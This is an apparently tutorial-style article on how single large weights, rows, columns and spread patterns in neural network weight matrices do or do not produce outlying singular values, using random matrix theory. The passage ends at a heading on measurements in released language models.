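# Outlying Weights and Outlying Singular Values in Neural Network Weight Matrices

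## Large weights, large singular values and bases

A neural network layer multiplies a list of n numbers x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, and passes on the m numbers y = Wx. The entries of W are the layer's weights, which start out random and change during training. To learn what training did to a matrix without running the network, researchers usually check either whether a few weights are far larger than the rest or whether a few singular values are far larger than the rest. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions.

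Searching a matrix for outlying weights often turns up different structure from searching it for outlying singular values, because rotating the coordinates in which the matrix is written changes its individual weights but not its singular values. A matrix can contain a weight 64 times as large as any other while all its singular values are equal, and it can have one very large singular value while none of its weights is unusually large.

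### What a row and a column stand for

Most current language models are transformers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, applies another to its result, and adds the output to the stream.

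Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. An up-projection matrix turns the residual vector into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, typically with four times as many neurons as residual coordinates. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately, and a down-projection matrix maps the neurons' values back to the residual stream. Many recent models add a gate-projection matrix, whose output multiplies the neurons' values one by one. Before each layer, a normalisation step divides the residual vector by its size and, in most models, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

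In the down-projection, column j is therefore the vector that neuron j adds to the stream when its value is one, and row i contains all the weights that feed residual coordinate i. The entry W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to coordinate i. In the up-projection, rows instead correspond to neurons and columns to residual coordinates.

### The singular value decomposition

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition,

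W = USVᵀ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Here U and V are orthogonal matrices, which are rotations, possibly combined with a reflection. Their columns u_k and v_k are the unit-length left and right singular vectors, and the diagonal of S contains the singular values s_k. Each term of the sum is a rank-one matrix that takes the component of the input along v_k, multiplies it by s_k, and outputs the result along u_k. The largest singular value is also the largest factor by which W can multiply the length of a vector, and *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) starts from this interpretation.

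Two relations tie the entries to the singular values. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of all the singular values. And no entry can be larger in magnitude than s₁, because W_ij = e_iᵀWe_j, where e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Beyond that the entries have a great deal of freedom, for the following reason. Let Q and R be any orthogonal matrices of the right sizes. Then

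QWR = QUSVᵀR = (QU) S (RᵀV)ᵀ.

Both QU and RᵀV are orthogonal, so the right-hand side is a singular value decomposition of QWR with the same S. Rotating the inputs and outputs of a matrix therefore changes its singular vectors but not its singular values. The entries can change completely. For example, 45-degree rotations on both sides turn a 2 × 2 matrix with a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere into a matrix with a 1 in every position, and both matrices have singular values 2 and 0.

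Any statistic that uses only the singular values therefore has the same value for W and for every QWR, so it cannot distinguish a matrix with one dominant weight from a rotated version in which no weight stands out.

### Four rank-one patterns

Suppose a matrix contains a single rank-one pattern of strength θ. The pattern can be concentrated on one coordinate or spread over many, separately on the output side and on the input side, which gives four cases. With u and v standing for unit vectors spread over many coordinates, they are a single entry θe_ie_jᵀ, a row θe_ivᵀ, a column θue_jᵀ and a spread pattern θuvᵀ. Here they are for 4 × 4 matrices, with θ = 4 and with u and v both equal to (½, ½, ½, ½):

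```
single entry      row            column         spread

0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0        0 2 0 0        1 1 1 1
0 4 0 0           2 2 2 2        0 2 0 0        1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0        0 2 0 0        1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0        0 2 0 0        1 1 1 1
```

All four matrices have the singular values 4, 0, 0, 0 and differ only in their singular vectors. These differences matter in a down-projection, where a single entry links one neuron to one residual coordinate, a row links many neurons to one coordinate, a column links one neuron to many coordinates, and a spread pattern links a mixture of neurons to a mixture of coordinates. Released language models contain examples of the concentrated patterns, including "super weights", which are single weights whose removal severely degrades the model, and "rogue dimensions", which are residual coordinates with unusually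 large weights or values.

The gap between the patterns widens as the matrix grows. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix with flat u and v, the largest entry is θ for the single entry, θ/64 for the row or column, and θ/4096 for the spread pattern. *Singular values of large non-central random matrices* (2018) states that if every entry of an M × N matrix equals μ, its only positive singular value is μ√(MN). A big matrix can therefore have a large singular value even when μ is tiny.

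The sizes of the entries do not settle the matter even when all of them are known. Compare the spread matrix above with the left-hand matrix here:

```
1  1  1  1        2  0  0  0  0
1 -1  1 -1        0  1  1  1  1
1  1 -1 -1        0  1 -1  1 -1
1 -1 -1  1        0  1  1 -1 -1
                  0  1 -1 -1  1
```

The left-hand matrix differs from the spread matrix only in the signs of its entries, which all have magnitude 1. Its rows are perpendicular and each has length 2, so all four singular values are 2 and none is an outlier. The right-hand matrix adds a row and a column that are zero except for a 2 in the corner. That entry is twice as large as any other, but all five singular values are still 2. The same construction works with a 4096 × 4096 block of plus and minus ones whose singular values are all 64. The corner entry can then be 64, and all the singular values are still equal.

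### Measures that depend on coordinates

To recover what the singular values leave out, one can examine the singular vectors. The usual summary is the inverse participation ratio, which comes from the physics of localised waves. For a unit vector v with n components it is

IPR(v) = v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_n⁴.

Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2001), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, give the two limits of the IPR as 1/n for a vector with equal components and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero component. The reciprocal 1/IPR is roughly the number of coordinates that contribute. A randomly chosen direction has an IPR above 1/n because its components vary in size. *An analysis of Cross-correlations in South African Market data* gives its expected IPR as 3/n.

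Being localised is a separate property from being at the top of the spectrum, as stock returns show. Plerou and colleagues computed the correlations between the returns of 1,000 US stocks and found a largest eigenvalue of about 50, whereas pure noise would have given at most 1.94. (The eigenvectors of a correlation matrix are singular vectors of the underlying table of standardised returns.) For that eigenvalue, 1/IPR was about 600, compared with about 333 for a random direction, so the eigenvector was flatter than random. Nearly every stock contributed, nearly always with the same sign, and Plerou and colleagues interpreted the vector as the movement of the market as a whole. The smallest eigenvalues had eigenvectors concentrated on pairs of closely correlated stocks, such as Texas Instruments and Micron.

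Another measure, entry kurtosis, is computed directly from the entries as their average fourth power divided by the square of their average square. (The textbook definition subtracts the mean first, which matters little for weights that average close to zero.) Kurtosis is 3 for Gaussian entries and higher for entries with heavier tails. For a pure rank-one pattern, the kurtosis about zero equals exactly mn · IPR(u) · IPR(v). The values for the four small patterns are as follows.

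| Pattern | Largest entry | Largest singular value | IPR of left vector | IPR of right vector | Entry kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Row | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Column | 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| Spread | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Kurtosis is not sensitive enough to reliably detect a single large weight in a large, noisy matrix. Setting one entry of a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix to 20 standard deviations raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 3.01, and setting it to 64 standard deviations raises the kurtosis to 4. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on where the weights are, so a matrix with its large weights in one row has the same kurtosis as a matrix with the same weights scattered at random.

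In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outlying singular values and also mapped every attention weight larger than four standard deviations to see where the large weights were. Their maps show bands along rows and columns that a spectrum cannot show. They rightly give little importance to isolated points, because a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix has about a thousand entries past four standard deviations by chance.

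IPR also has a limitation when several singular values are equal. The decomposition then does not determine their singular vectors, and any rotated set within the same subspace is equally valid. In the 5 × 5 matrix above, the choice is completely free, so the IPR of its singular vectors is meaningless even though the matrix has a large corner entry.

### Privileged bases

Rotating a matrix can make a large weight vanish, so whether the weight is meaningful depends on whether the network treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes them special. The standard example is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate.

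The common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore generally changes what the network computes, and no adjustment of the neighbouring matrices can undo the change. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, so it is meaningful to ask whether each neuron represents something recognisable, although it may not.

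The residual stream is different, because only linear maps and normalisation act on it. If every residual vector x is replaced by Rx, where R is a rotation, a matrix W that takes its input from the stream becomes WRᵀ, and one that adds its output to the stream becomes RW. Since WRᵀRx = Wx, every layer receives the same input. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, states that for this to work the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix must share the same R. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the outputs stay the same and notes that such a transformation can therefore generally go undetected.

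Normalisation complicates this slightly. Dividing a vector by its root-mean-square size commutes with rotation, because rotation preserves length, but multiplying each coordinate by its own gain does not. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) therefore lists per-channel gains among the things that single out coordinates. To avoid this problem, one can multiply the gains into the next matrix, which leaves the function unchanged, and then rotate. Some models also subtract the mean of the coordinates, which singles out another direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal.

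Each column of a down-projection belongs to a neuron, so a column pattern is tied to an identifiable component of the network. The rows belong to residual coordinates, which the linear maps alone do not single out. A rotation R of the residual space turns a row pattern θe_ivᵀ into θ(Re_i)vᵀ, which is typically spread over all the rows, and the rotated network computes exactly the same function.

The linear maps in a transformer give it no reason to prefer particular residual axes, so large row patterns should be rare. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reason that a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction of a d-dimensional stream should contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate, and that the values in a residual vector should then have a kurtosis of 3. They measured far higher kurtosis in a 200-million-parameter model,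 and almost exactly 3 after applying a random rotation to the same vectors. A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, though a kurtosis of 3 is not evidence against one, because the features might themselves be Gaussian. Trained models therefore do prefer certain residual axes, and Elhage and his co-authors suspect that the optimiser is the cause.

### The bulk: what noise alone produces

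Calling a singular value an outlier requires a baseline. The usual one is a matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its singular values do not scatter at will. As the matrix grows they fill a fixed range, the bulk, with a density that Marchenko and Pastur derived in 1967. In the form that Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use for language models, and for m ≤ n, it is

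p(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πσ²ms), with s₊ = σ(√n + √m) and s₋ = σ(√n − √m).

The density is zero outside that range. The upper limit, σ(√m + √n), is called the bulk edge, and a singular value clearly above it is called a spectral spike. For an n × n matrix, the density curve is a quarter of an ellipse running from 0 to 2σ√n.

A down-projection with 4,096 residual coordinates and 16,384 neurons, filled with noise of standard deviation σ, has singular values between 64σ and 192σ, because the square roots of its dimensions are 64 and 128 and the bounds are their difference and sum times σ. Adding 50σ to a single weight would make it an extreme outlier on a histogram of the weights, but the added matrix has a singular value of only 50σ. That is below all the singular values of the noise, so the largest ones barely change. Adding 0.1σ to every weight instead would not stand out on a histogram,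 but that added matrix has a singular value of 0.1σ × √(4096 × 16384), about 819σ, which is more than four times the upper edge of the noise.

The edge is sharp even for finite matrices. For Gaussian entries with σ = 1, the probability that the largest singular value exceeds √m + √n by t or more is at most 2exp(−t²/2) (Vershynin). In the example, a largest singular value above 197 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 matrices.

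The Bai–Yin law places the largest singular value at the edge of the bulk when the entries are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and a finite fourth moment, as *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019) states it. The entries need not be Gaussian, but if their tails are heavy enough to make the fourth moment infinite, individual large entries can produce large singular values without any wider pattern in the matrix. The baseline also covers the singular vectors. Prakash and Martin (2026) note in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* that the bulk's singular vectors are spread out, with about 1/n of the squared length on each of n coordinates. A spike's singular vector may be localised or spread out.

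Applying the baseline to a trained matrix requires a value for σ, but the true value is unknown. Staats and colleagues use the standard deviation of the matrix's own weights, which is conservative when the spikes are strong. If spikes account for half of the total squared weight, the measured standard deviation is √2 times that of the noise, so the estimated edge rises by the same factor and weaker spikes fall below it.

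The bulk of a trained matrix can also hold information the model needs, even though it resembles noise. Dewage and colleagues deleted randomly chosen singular values below the threshold from the attention matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, as many as there were above it. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%.

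## How large a weight, a row or a shared pattern must be to produce a spike

Adding 50σ to one weight of a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix of noise barely moves its largest singular values. A bigger addition eventually does, and random matrix theory gives the size at which this begins. In an m × n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation σ, a single weight of size θ produces a spike only if

θ > σ(mn)^(1/4).

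This detection threshold, measured in standard deviations, is the fourth root of the number of weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, the shape of the down-projections in LLaMA-2-7B, it is about 82σ. The examples below use this shape unless stated otherwise.

If all 45 million weights of such a matrix were Gaussian noise, the largest would be about 5.6σ. A weight of 20σ or 50σ is therefore an obvious outlier among the weights, but it does not produce a spike at the top of the singular value spectrum.

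### One large weight in noise

*On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices* (Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, 2006) works out the effect of one large entry by following how it feeds back on itself through the noise. The paper gives the steps for symmetric matrices and states the result for rectangular ones. The rectangular version of the argument follows.

Let W = Z + θe_ie_jᵀ, where Z is the noise, and suppose W has a singular value s above the bulk, with singular vectors u and v. Then Wv = su and Wᵀu = sv. Coordinate i of the first equation and coordinate j of the second are

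```
θ v_j + Σ_b Z_ib v_b = s u_i
θ u_i + Σ_a Z_aj u_a = s v_j
```

Both sums don't cancel to nearly zero, even though the entries of Z have random signs, because u and v depend on Z. For any other column b, s·v_b contains the term Z_ib u_i. If u_i is large, v_b therefore tends to have the same sign as Z_ib u_i, so the products Z_ib v_b tend to have the same sign as u_i and add up.

Both sums are thus proportional to the component that causes them. Call the first one A·u_i and the second one B·v_j. An ordinary column b has the same kind of feedback, so s·v_b equals Z_ib u_i plus B·v_b plus a remainder unrelated to Z_ib. The part of v_b caused by Z_ib is then Z_ib u_i/(s − B). Multiplying by Z_ib and summing over n columns, with σ² as the average of Z_ib², gives A. The same reasoning over m rows gives B:

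```
A = nσ²/(s − B)        B = mσ²/(s − A)
```

The two equations for the large weight now read θv_j = (s − A)u_i and θu_i = (s − B)v_j. Multiplying them gives θ² = (s − A)(s − B), which leaves three equations for A, B and s. To solve them, multiply the formulas for A and B, which gives AB = mnσ⁴/θ². Then rewrite the same formulas as As = nσ² + AB and Bs = mσ² + AB, and multiply those. The result is

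s = √((θ² + mσ²)(θ² + nσ²)) / θ.

The two square roots in the numerator are roughly the lengths of row i and column j, so s is the product of those lengths divided by the weight they share.

To see where the threshold comes from, square the formula:

s² = θ² + (m + n)σ² + mnσ⁴/θ².

The right-hand side is smallest when θ = σ(mn)^(1/4), where it equals σ²(√m + √n)², the square of the bulk edge. For smaller θ, s would grow under the formula as the weight shrinks, which cannot be right because a weight of zero leaves only noise. The solution is spurious there, and the top singular value stays at the edge.

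The singular vectors change gradually. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give the share of each vector's squared length that lies along the planted pattern. For a single weight in an n × n matrix, the share of the left vector on coordinate i and the share of the right vector on coordinate j are both

1 − nσ²/θ².

This is zero at the threshold, 17% when the weight is 1.1 times the threshold, 75% at twice the threshold and 89% at three times. In a rectangular matrix the two shares differ:

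```
u_i² = (θ⁴ − mnσ⁴) / (θ²(θ² + mσ²))
v_j² = (θ⁴ − mnσ⁴) / (θ²(θ² + nσ²))
```

Both would be negative below the threshold, which also indicates that no such solution exists there. The formulas give the following results for the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, whose bulk edge is at about 169σ.

| Size of the weight | Top singular value | Left vector's share on the weight's row | Right vector's share on the weight's column |
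|---|---|---|---|
| 50σ | 169σ | about 0 | about 0 |
| 90σ | 170σ | 21% | 13% |
| 100σ | 172σ | 39% | 26% |
| 150σ | 199σ | 77% | 61% |
| 200σ | 237σ | 88% | 76% |
| 300σ | 325σ | 95% | 89% |

A weight of 100σ can produce a singular value of 172σ because noise also contributes to the singular value. The singular value equals uᵀWv, and the planted weight contributes only θu_iv_j, about 32σ. The other 140σ comes from noise that happens to line up with the large weight, which the singular vectors capture. When the weight is 200σ, it contributes more than the noise does, 164σ compared with 73σ.

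Just above the threshold, the top singular vector is still mostly noise, so a search for vectors with nearly all their length on one coordinate would miss the weight. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is more sensitive. For the 100σ weight, the left singular vector has an IPR of about 0.39² ≈ 0.15, compared with 3/4096 ≈ 0.0007 for a random direction.

Biroli and his co-authors simulated the symmetric version with random matrices of size 1,000 and 2,000. They plotted the largest eigenvalue and the IPR of its eigenvector against the largest entry, and both followed the predicted curves. In this version the IPR cannot exceed one half, because each off-diagonal entry appears twice and the eigenvector concentrates on two coordinates.

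### Larger matrices hide single weights better

A 200 × 200 matrix has a threshold of about 14σ and a bulk edge of about 28σ. Adding a weight of 20σ produces a singular value of 30σ, and half the squared length of each corresponding singular vector lies on the weight's own coordinate. In the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, the same weight is only a quarter of the threshold and has no visible effect. A weight of 100σ produces a singular value of 102σ in the small matrix, with 98% of each vector's squared length on the weight's coordinate. In the large matrix, it produces a singular value only just above the bulk edge.

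The largest weight that noise produces grows only slightly with matrix size, from about 4σ in the small matrix to 5.6σ in the large one. The range of weights that stand out on a histogram but not in the spectrum therefore widens from roughly 4σ–14σ to 6σ–82σ. Experiments on toy networks can easily mislead, because a weight large enough to produce a spike in a small layer may not produce one in a layer of realistic size.

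### Rows, columns and spread patterns

For Gaussian noise, the threshold applies to every rank-one pattern θpqᵀ with unit vectors p and q. Rotations can turn p into e_i and q into e_j without changing any singular values, and the rotated noise is still Gaussian with the same σ. A row, a column and a spread pattern therefore each need the same total strength as a single weight, which is 82σ in the example. They differ in how large each individual weight must be.

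Take a row whose weights have standard deviation τσ while all others have standard deviation σ. The excess amounts to a row pattern of strength σ√(τ² − 1)·√n. Comparing this with the threshold gives the condition

τ² > 1 + √(m/n) for a row, and τ² > 1 + √(n/m) for a column.

With m = 4,096 rows and n = 11,008 columns, a row must have a standard deviation 1.27 times that of the other rows to produce a spike, and a column must have one 1.62 times that of the other columns. The threshold is lower for a row because the excess adds up over more weights. In a square matrix, both thresholds are √2.

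Shifting every weight by μ adds a pattern of strength μ√(mn). A spike appears when the strength exceeds σ(mn)^(1/4), so the smallest shift that produces one is σ/(mn)^(1/4), or about σ/82. The number 82 appears again because √(mn), the ratio of the pattern's strength to the size of its entries, is the square of (mn)^(1/4). The shifts can also vary in sign, as long as the signs form a rank-one pattern, meaning that each is a row sign times a column sign.

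The row condition is a well-known result in statistics. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* for M samples of N variables, where one direction in the data has variance ℓ and all the others have variance 1. When M ≥ N, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the rest only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √(N/M). With the variables in rows and the samples in columns, this becomes the condition for τ² above. Statisticians now call the change at this threshold the BBP transition.

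The transition also changes how the top eigenvalue fluctuates. Below the critical value, the top eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as in pure noise, with a spread proportional to M^(−2/3). Above it, the spread is proportional to M^(−1/2), and the distribution is Gaussian if there is a single spike. A formula that Baik and colleagues quote for pure Gaussian noise implies that the top singular value in the 4,096 × 11,008 example varies by only about 0.2σ between draws. A spike at 172σ is therefore easy to distinguish from the edge at 169σ, provided the rest of the matrix is noise and σ is known.

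Their proof covers complex Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same critical value for real data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) proved that the threshold and location of the separated eigenvalues are the same for real or complex entries, Gaussian or not, provided the entries have a finite fourth moment. The paper also covers matrices with more rows than columns, which gives the column condition after transposing.

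Their simulations suggest that the limit predicts the eigenvalues well even for matrices of modest size. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,000 columns, they gave two directions 3 and 4 times the variance of the rest. The theory predicts eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian entries gave 3.78 and 4.59, and entries of plus or minus one gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 100 rows and 200 columns, the results were still within about 5% of the prediction.

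A row with unusually small entries can also produce an outlier. In the same simulation, Baik and Silverstein gave a third direction a tenth of the normal variance, and an eigenvalue appeared near the predicted 0.044, below the bulk's lower edge at 0.086. This happens when the matrix has more columns than rows and the direction's variance is less than 1 − √(m/n) times the normal variance. In the 4,096 × 11,008 example, a row would produce an outlying small singular value if its standard deviation were less than about 0.62 times that of the others. A column with unusually small entries would not, because the other columns would still span all 4,096 output dimensions.

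Singular values are a rather insensitive way to find a row with unusually large weights. The length of a noise row in the example is about 105σ and varies by only about 0.7σ, so a row with a standard deviation 3% above the others already stands out in a list of row lengths. To produce a spike, its standard deviation must be 27% above the others. Singular values are better for finding a spread pattern with mixed signs, because no single weight, row or column looks unusual. The following table compares what each kind of check can find in the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix.

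| Pattern | Roughly when a coordinate check notices it | When it produces a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 6σ, in a histogram of weights | 82σ |
| Row | standard deviation 1.03 times the others', in a list of row lengths | 1.27 times |
| Column | standard deviation 1.05 times the others', in a list of column lengths | 1.62 times |
| Spread evenly, mixed signs | not at any size near the spectral threshold | σ/82 in each weight |

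A row can reach its spectral threshold without containing any outlying weight. The largest of 11,008 Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1.27σ is typically about 5σ, which is smaller than the largest weight expected elsewhere in the matrix. A single row can therefore produce a spike even though its weights don't stand out on a histogram of the matrix's weights.

### Several large weights at once

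Large weights in the same row form a single row pattern with strength √(w₁² + w₂² + …), and the same is true within a column. Sixteen weights of 25σ in one row have a combined strength of 25σ × √16 = 100σ and produce a spike at 172σ, even though each weight is less than a third of the threshold. Eleven such weights would be just enough to produce a spike.

If no two of the sixteen weights share a row or a column, they are sixteen separate rank-one patterns. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that, for a fixed number of patterns in a large noise matrix, each must pass the threshold separately, so sixteen such weights of 25σ produce no spike.

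When the weights are in a small block, their signs matter. If all the signs are equal, a 4 × 4 block of 25σ weights is a single pattern of strength 100σ. If the signs make the four rows perpendicular, the block has four singular values of 50σ, all below the threshold.

| Arrangement of sixteen weights of 25σ | Strengths of the patterns | Spike? |
|---|---|---|
| All in one row or one column | one of 100σ | yes, at 172σ |
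| 4 × 4 block, equal signs | one of 100σ | yes, at 172σ |
| 4 × 4 block, perpendicular rows | four of 50σ | no |
| Scattered | sixteen of 25σ | no |

The magnitudes of the weights are the same in all four arrangements, and so are the kurtosis about zero and the sum of squares.

Thousands of large weights scattered through a matrix begin to act as extra noise. About 4,500 weights of 20σ, with random positions and signs, would raise the variance of the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix by 4% and move its bulk edge from 169σ to about 172σ. A single weight of 100σ produces a spike at about the same value, but the scattered weights move the whole upper end of the spectrum, so no singular value stands clear of the others.

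### Heavy-tailed weights

Large weights can also arise because all the weights come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the probability that a weight exceeds x in magnitude falls like x^(−α) for large x. The largest of mn such weights then grows like (mn)^(1/α), while the detection threshold grows like (mn)^(1/4). As the matrix gets bigger, the largest weights therefore outgrow the threshold if α is below 4 and fall behind it if α is above 4.

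Four is also the exponent at which the average fourth power of a weight becomes infinite. The two exponents match because a weight exactly at the threshold satisfies θ⁴ = mnσ⁴, so it alone adds 1 to the entry kurtosis. If the fourth moment is finite, weights that add this much become rarer as the matrix grows.

Soshnikov (2004), in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices*, proved the first theorem of this kind, for symmetric matrices with α below 2. In the limit, the largest eigenvalues have the same joint distribution as the magnitudes of the largest entries. His proof shows that the top eigenvalue is at least close to the magnitude of the largest entry, because a vector with equal weight on that entry's two coordinates gives nearly that value, and at most the largest sum of magnitudes along a row. These bounds nearly coincide because two huge entries almost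 never share a row in such a heavy-tailed matrix, and the other entries in a row with a huge entry add up to much less than that entry.

*Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of heavy tailed random matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) extends the result to all α below 4, assuming the entries have mean zero when α is 2 or more. It also proves the result for rectangular matrices, where the largest singular values follow the largest entries. For α between 2 and 4, the bulk keeps its usual shape, and the spikes above it make up a vanishing fraction of the spectrum.

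Auffinger and Tang (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of sparse, heavy tailed random matrices*, showed that the left singular vector of each top singular value also localises, converging to a single coordinate, the row of the corresponding large entry. On the other side of the dividing line, the top singular values return to the bulk edge, and the number of coordinates that make up nearly all of a singular vector's squared length grows with the matrix.

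At α = 4, the largest entry may or may not produce a spike, even in an infinitely large matrix. *More Limiting Distributions for Eigenvalues of Wigner Matrices* (Diaconu, 2022) proved this for symmetric matrices, as Biroli and his co-authors had predicted. When the matrix is divided by σ√n, the bulk edge is at 2 and an entry must exceed 1 in absolute value to produce a spike. If the largest absolute value x is below 1, the top eigenvalue is 2, and otherwise it is x + 1/x. If the probability that a unit-variance entry exceeds t in absolute value is close to c/t⁴ for large t, a spike appears with probability 1 − exp(−c/2), which is about 39% for c = 1.

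Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, proved that the top singular value of a rectangular random matrix fluctuates as it does for Gaussian noise exactly when x⁴ times the probability that an entry exceeds x in absolute value goes to zero as x grows.

These theorems describe the limit of infinite size, and matrices of practical size can behave quite differently. In one simulation with α = 5, where spikes should disappear as the matrix grows, Biroli and colleagues found that a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix had a 75% chance of containing an entry above the threshold. There is little need to estimate α for a trained matrix, because one can compare its largest weight with the threshold directly.

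A spike from a heavy tail can also look like a shared pattern. Biroli and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue for 500 unrelated series of 1,000 returns each, using α = 3, which they consider reasonable for stock returns within a day. It was about 8, well above the bulk edge of 2.9. From the eigenvalue alone, an analyst could mistake one extreme return for a market-wide movement. The eigenvector would show the difference, because it would be concentrated on one stock.

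#### Sparse matrices

Setting most of a matrix to zero makes the remaining large weights easier to detect. Auffinger and Tang studied matrices in which a typical row has about n^μ nonzero entries at random positions, with μ between 0 and 1. The largest entries control the top singular values whenever

α < 2(1 + 1/μ).

The condition comes from comparing how fast the largest entry and the bulk edge grow with n. A matrix with about n^(1+μ) nonzero entries has a largest entry of order n^((1+μ)/α). Its bulk edge is of order n^(μ/2), because each row has only about n^μ nonzero entries. A full matrix has μ = 1, which gives the familiar limit of α = 4. With μ = ½, or about 100 nonzero weights per row when n = 10,000, the limit rises to 6. With μ = 0, every power-law tail is heavy enough to produce a spike.

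The threshold for a single planted weight falls in the same way. Randomly deleting 99% of the noise in the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix reduces its standard deviation to 0.1σ, which lowers the threshold from 82σ to about 8σ. A large weight that survives the deletion can therefore start to produce a spike even though its value is unchanged.

### When the rest of the matrix is learned

In a trained network the other weights aren't independent noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi have a more general criterion that replaces σ with the actual spectrum of the rest of the matrix. Let t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … ≥ t_m be the singular values of the matrix without the planted pattern, with m ≤ n. For large matrices, a pattern of strength θ produces a spike at the value s above t₁ that solves

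```
[ (1/m) Σ_k s/(s² − t_k²) ] × [ (1/n) ( Σ_k s/(s² − t_k²) + (n − m)/s ) ] = 1/θ²
```

The left-hand side decreases as s moves up from the edge of the spectrum. If D is its value at the edge, a solution exists only when θ exceeds 1/√D. For independent noise, this reproduces the threshold σ(mn)^(1/4). The sums stand for averages over a smooth density of singular values. With a finite list, the term for t₁ diverges as s approaches t₁, so the equation always has a solution just above t₁, and the spectrum must be smoothed before the formula can be used to find a threshold.

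The threshold therefore depends on the shape of the spectrum near its top. It is positive when the density falls gradually to zero at the edge, as it does for noise, but it can be zero when many singular values are concentrated at the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the example of a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. Adding a pattern of any strength θ > 0 raises the top one to (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2.

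The criterion assumes that the pattern has no special position relative to the singular vectors of the rest of the matrix. This assumption can fail in learned matrices, and the failure can determine whether a spike appears. In the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 block of plus and minus ones, whose singular values are all 64, adding 64 to one positive entry raises the largest singular value to 104, close to the 103.6 that the criterion predicts. A weight of 64 in a separate corner produces no spike, because it has no other weights in its row or column to reinforce it, whereas the entry inside the block has thousands.

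A weight's position can also lower the threshold. A large weight can add to an existing spike if the leading singular vectors already have large entries at its row and column, so even one well below 82σ may noticeably change the top singular value.

Estimating σ is also difficult because strong learned patterns inflate the standard deviation of the weights. If the estimate is √2 times the true value, a weight of 100σ appears to be only 71 standard deviations, below the threshold of 82, and its spike at 172σ falls below the estimated edge of 239σ. The noise level may also vary between rows, in which case no single σ is correct.

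Learned patterns also produce singular values above the noise. In pure noise, a weight of 200σ produces a singular value of 237σ. If learned patterns have filled the spectrum up to 300σ, a singular value near 237σ is one among many, and its size alone doesn't show that a single weight produced it.

Its singular vectors may not point to the weight either, because vectors with nearby singular values mix. Suppose two patterns would have singular values 3σ apart on their own, and the rest of the matrix couples them with a strength of 1.5σ. The coupling rotates each singular vector by 22.5 degrees, so each takes about 15% of its squared length from the other pattern. If the two values were equal, even a tiny coupling would mix the patterns equally. Noise by itself couples any two fixed directions with a strength of about σ, so mixing is likely wherever learned singular values are only a few σ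 apart. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi find no mixing between patterns of different strengths, but in their limit the gaps between strengths grow in proportion to the bulk edge, so they become far larger than σ.

Whatever the other weights are, changing a single weight can lift at most one singular value above the old maximum. The change has rank one, so the singular values before and after it interlace, and the second largest afterwards cannot exceed the largest before. If a weight is larger in magnitude than every singular value the matrix would have with that weight set to zero, it must produce a new maximum, because no entry's magnitude can exceed the top singular value.

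The simplest way to check whether a spike depends on a particular weight is to set that weight to zero and recompute the singular values. This requires no estimate of σ and no assumption about noise. If the spike disappears, it depended on that weight, although it may have depended just as much on other weights in the same row or column.

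## Outlying weights and rows measured in released language models

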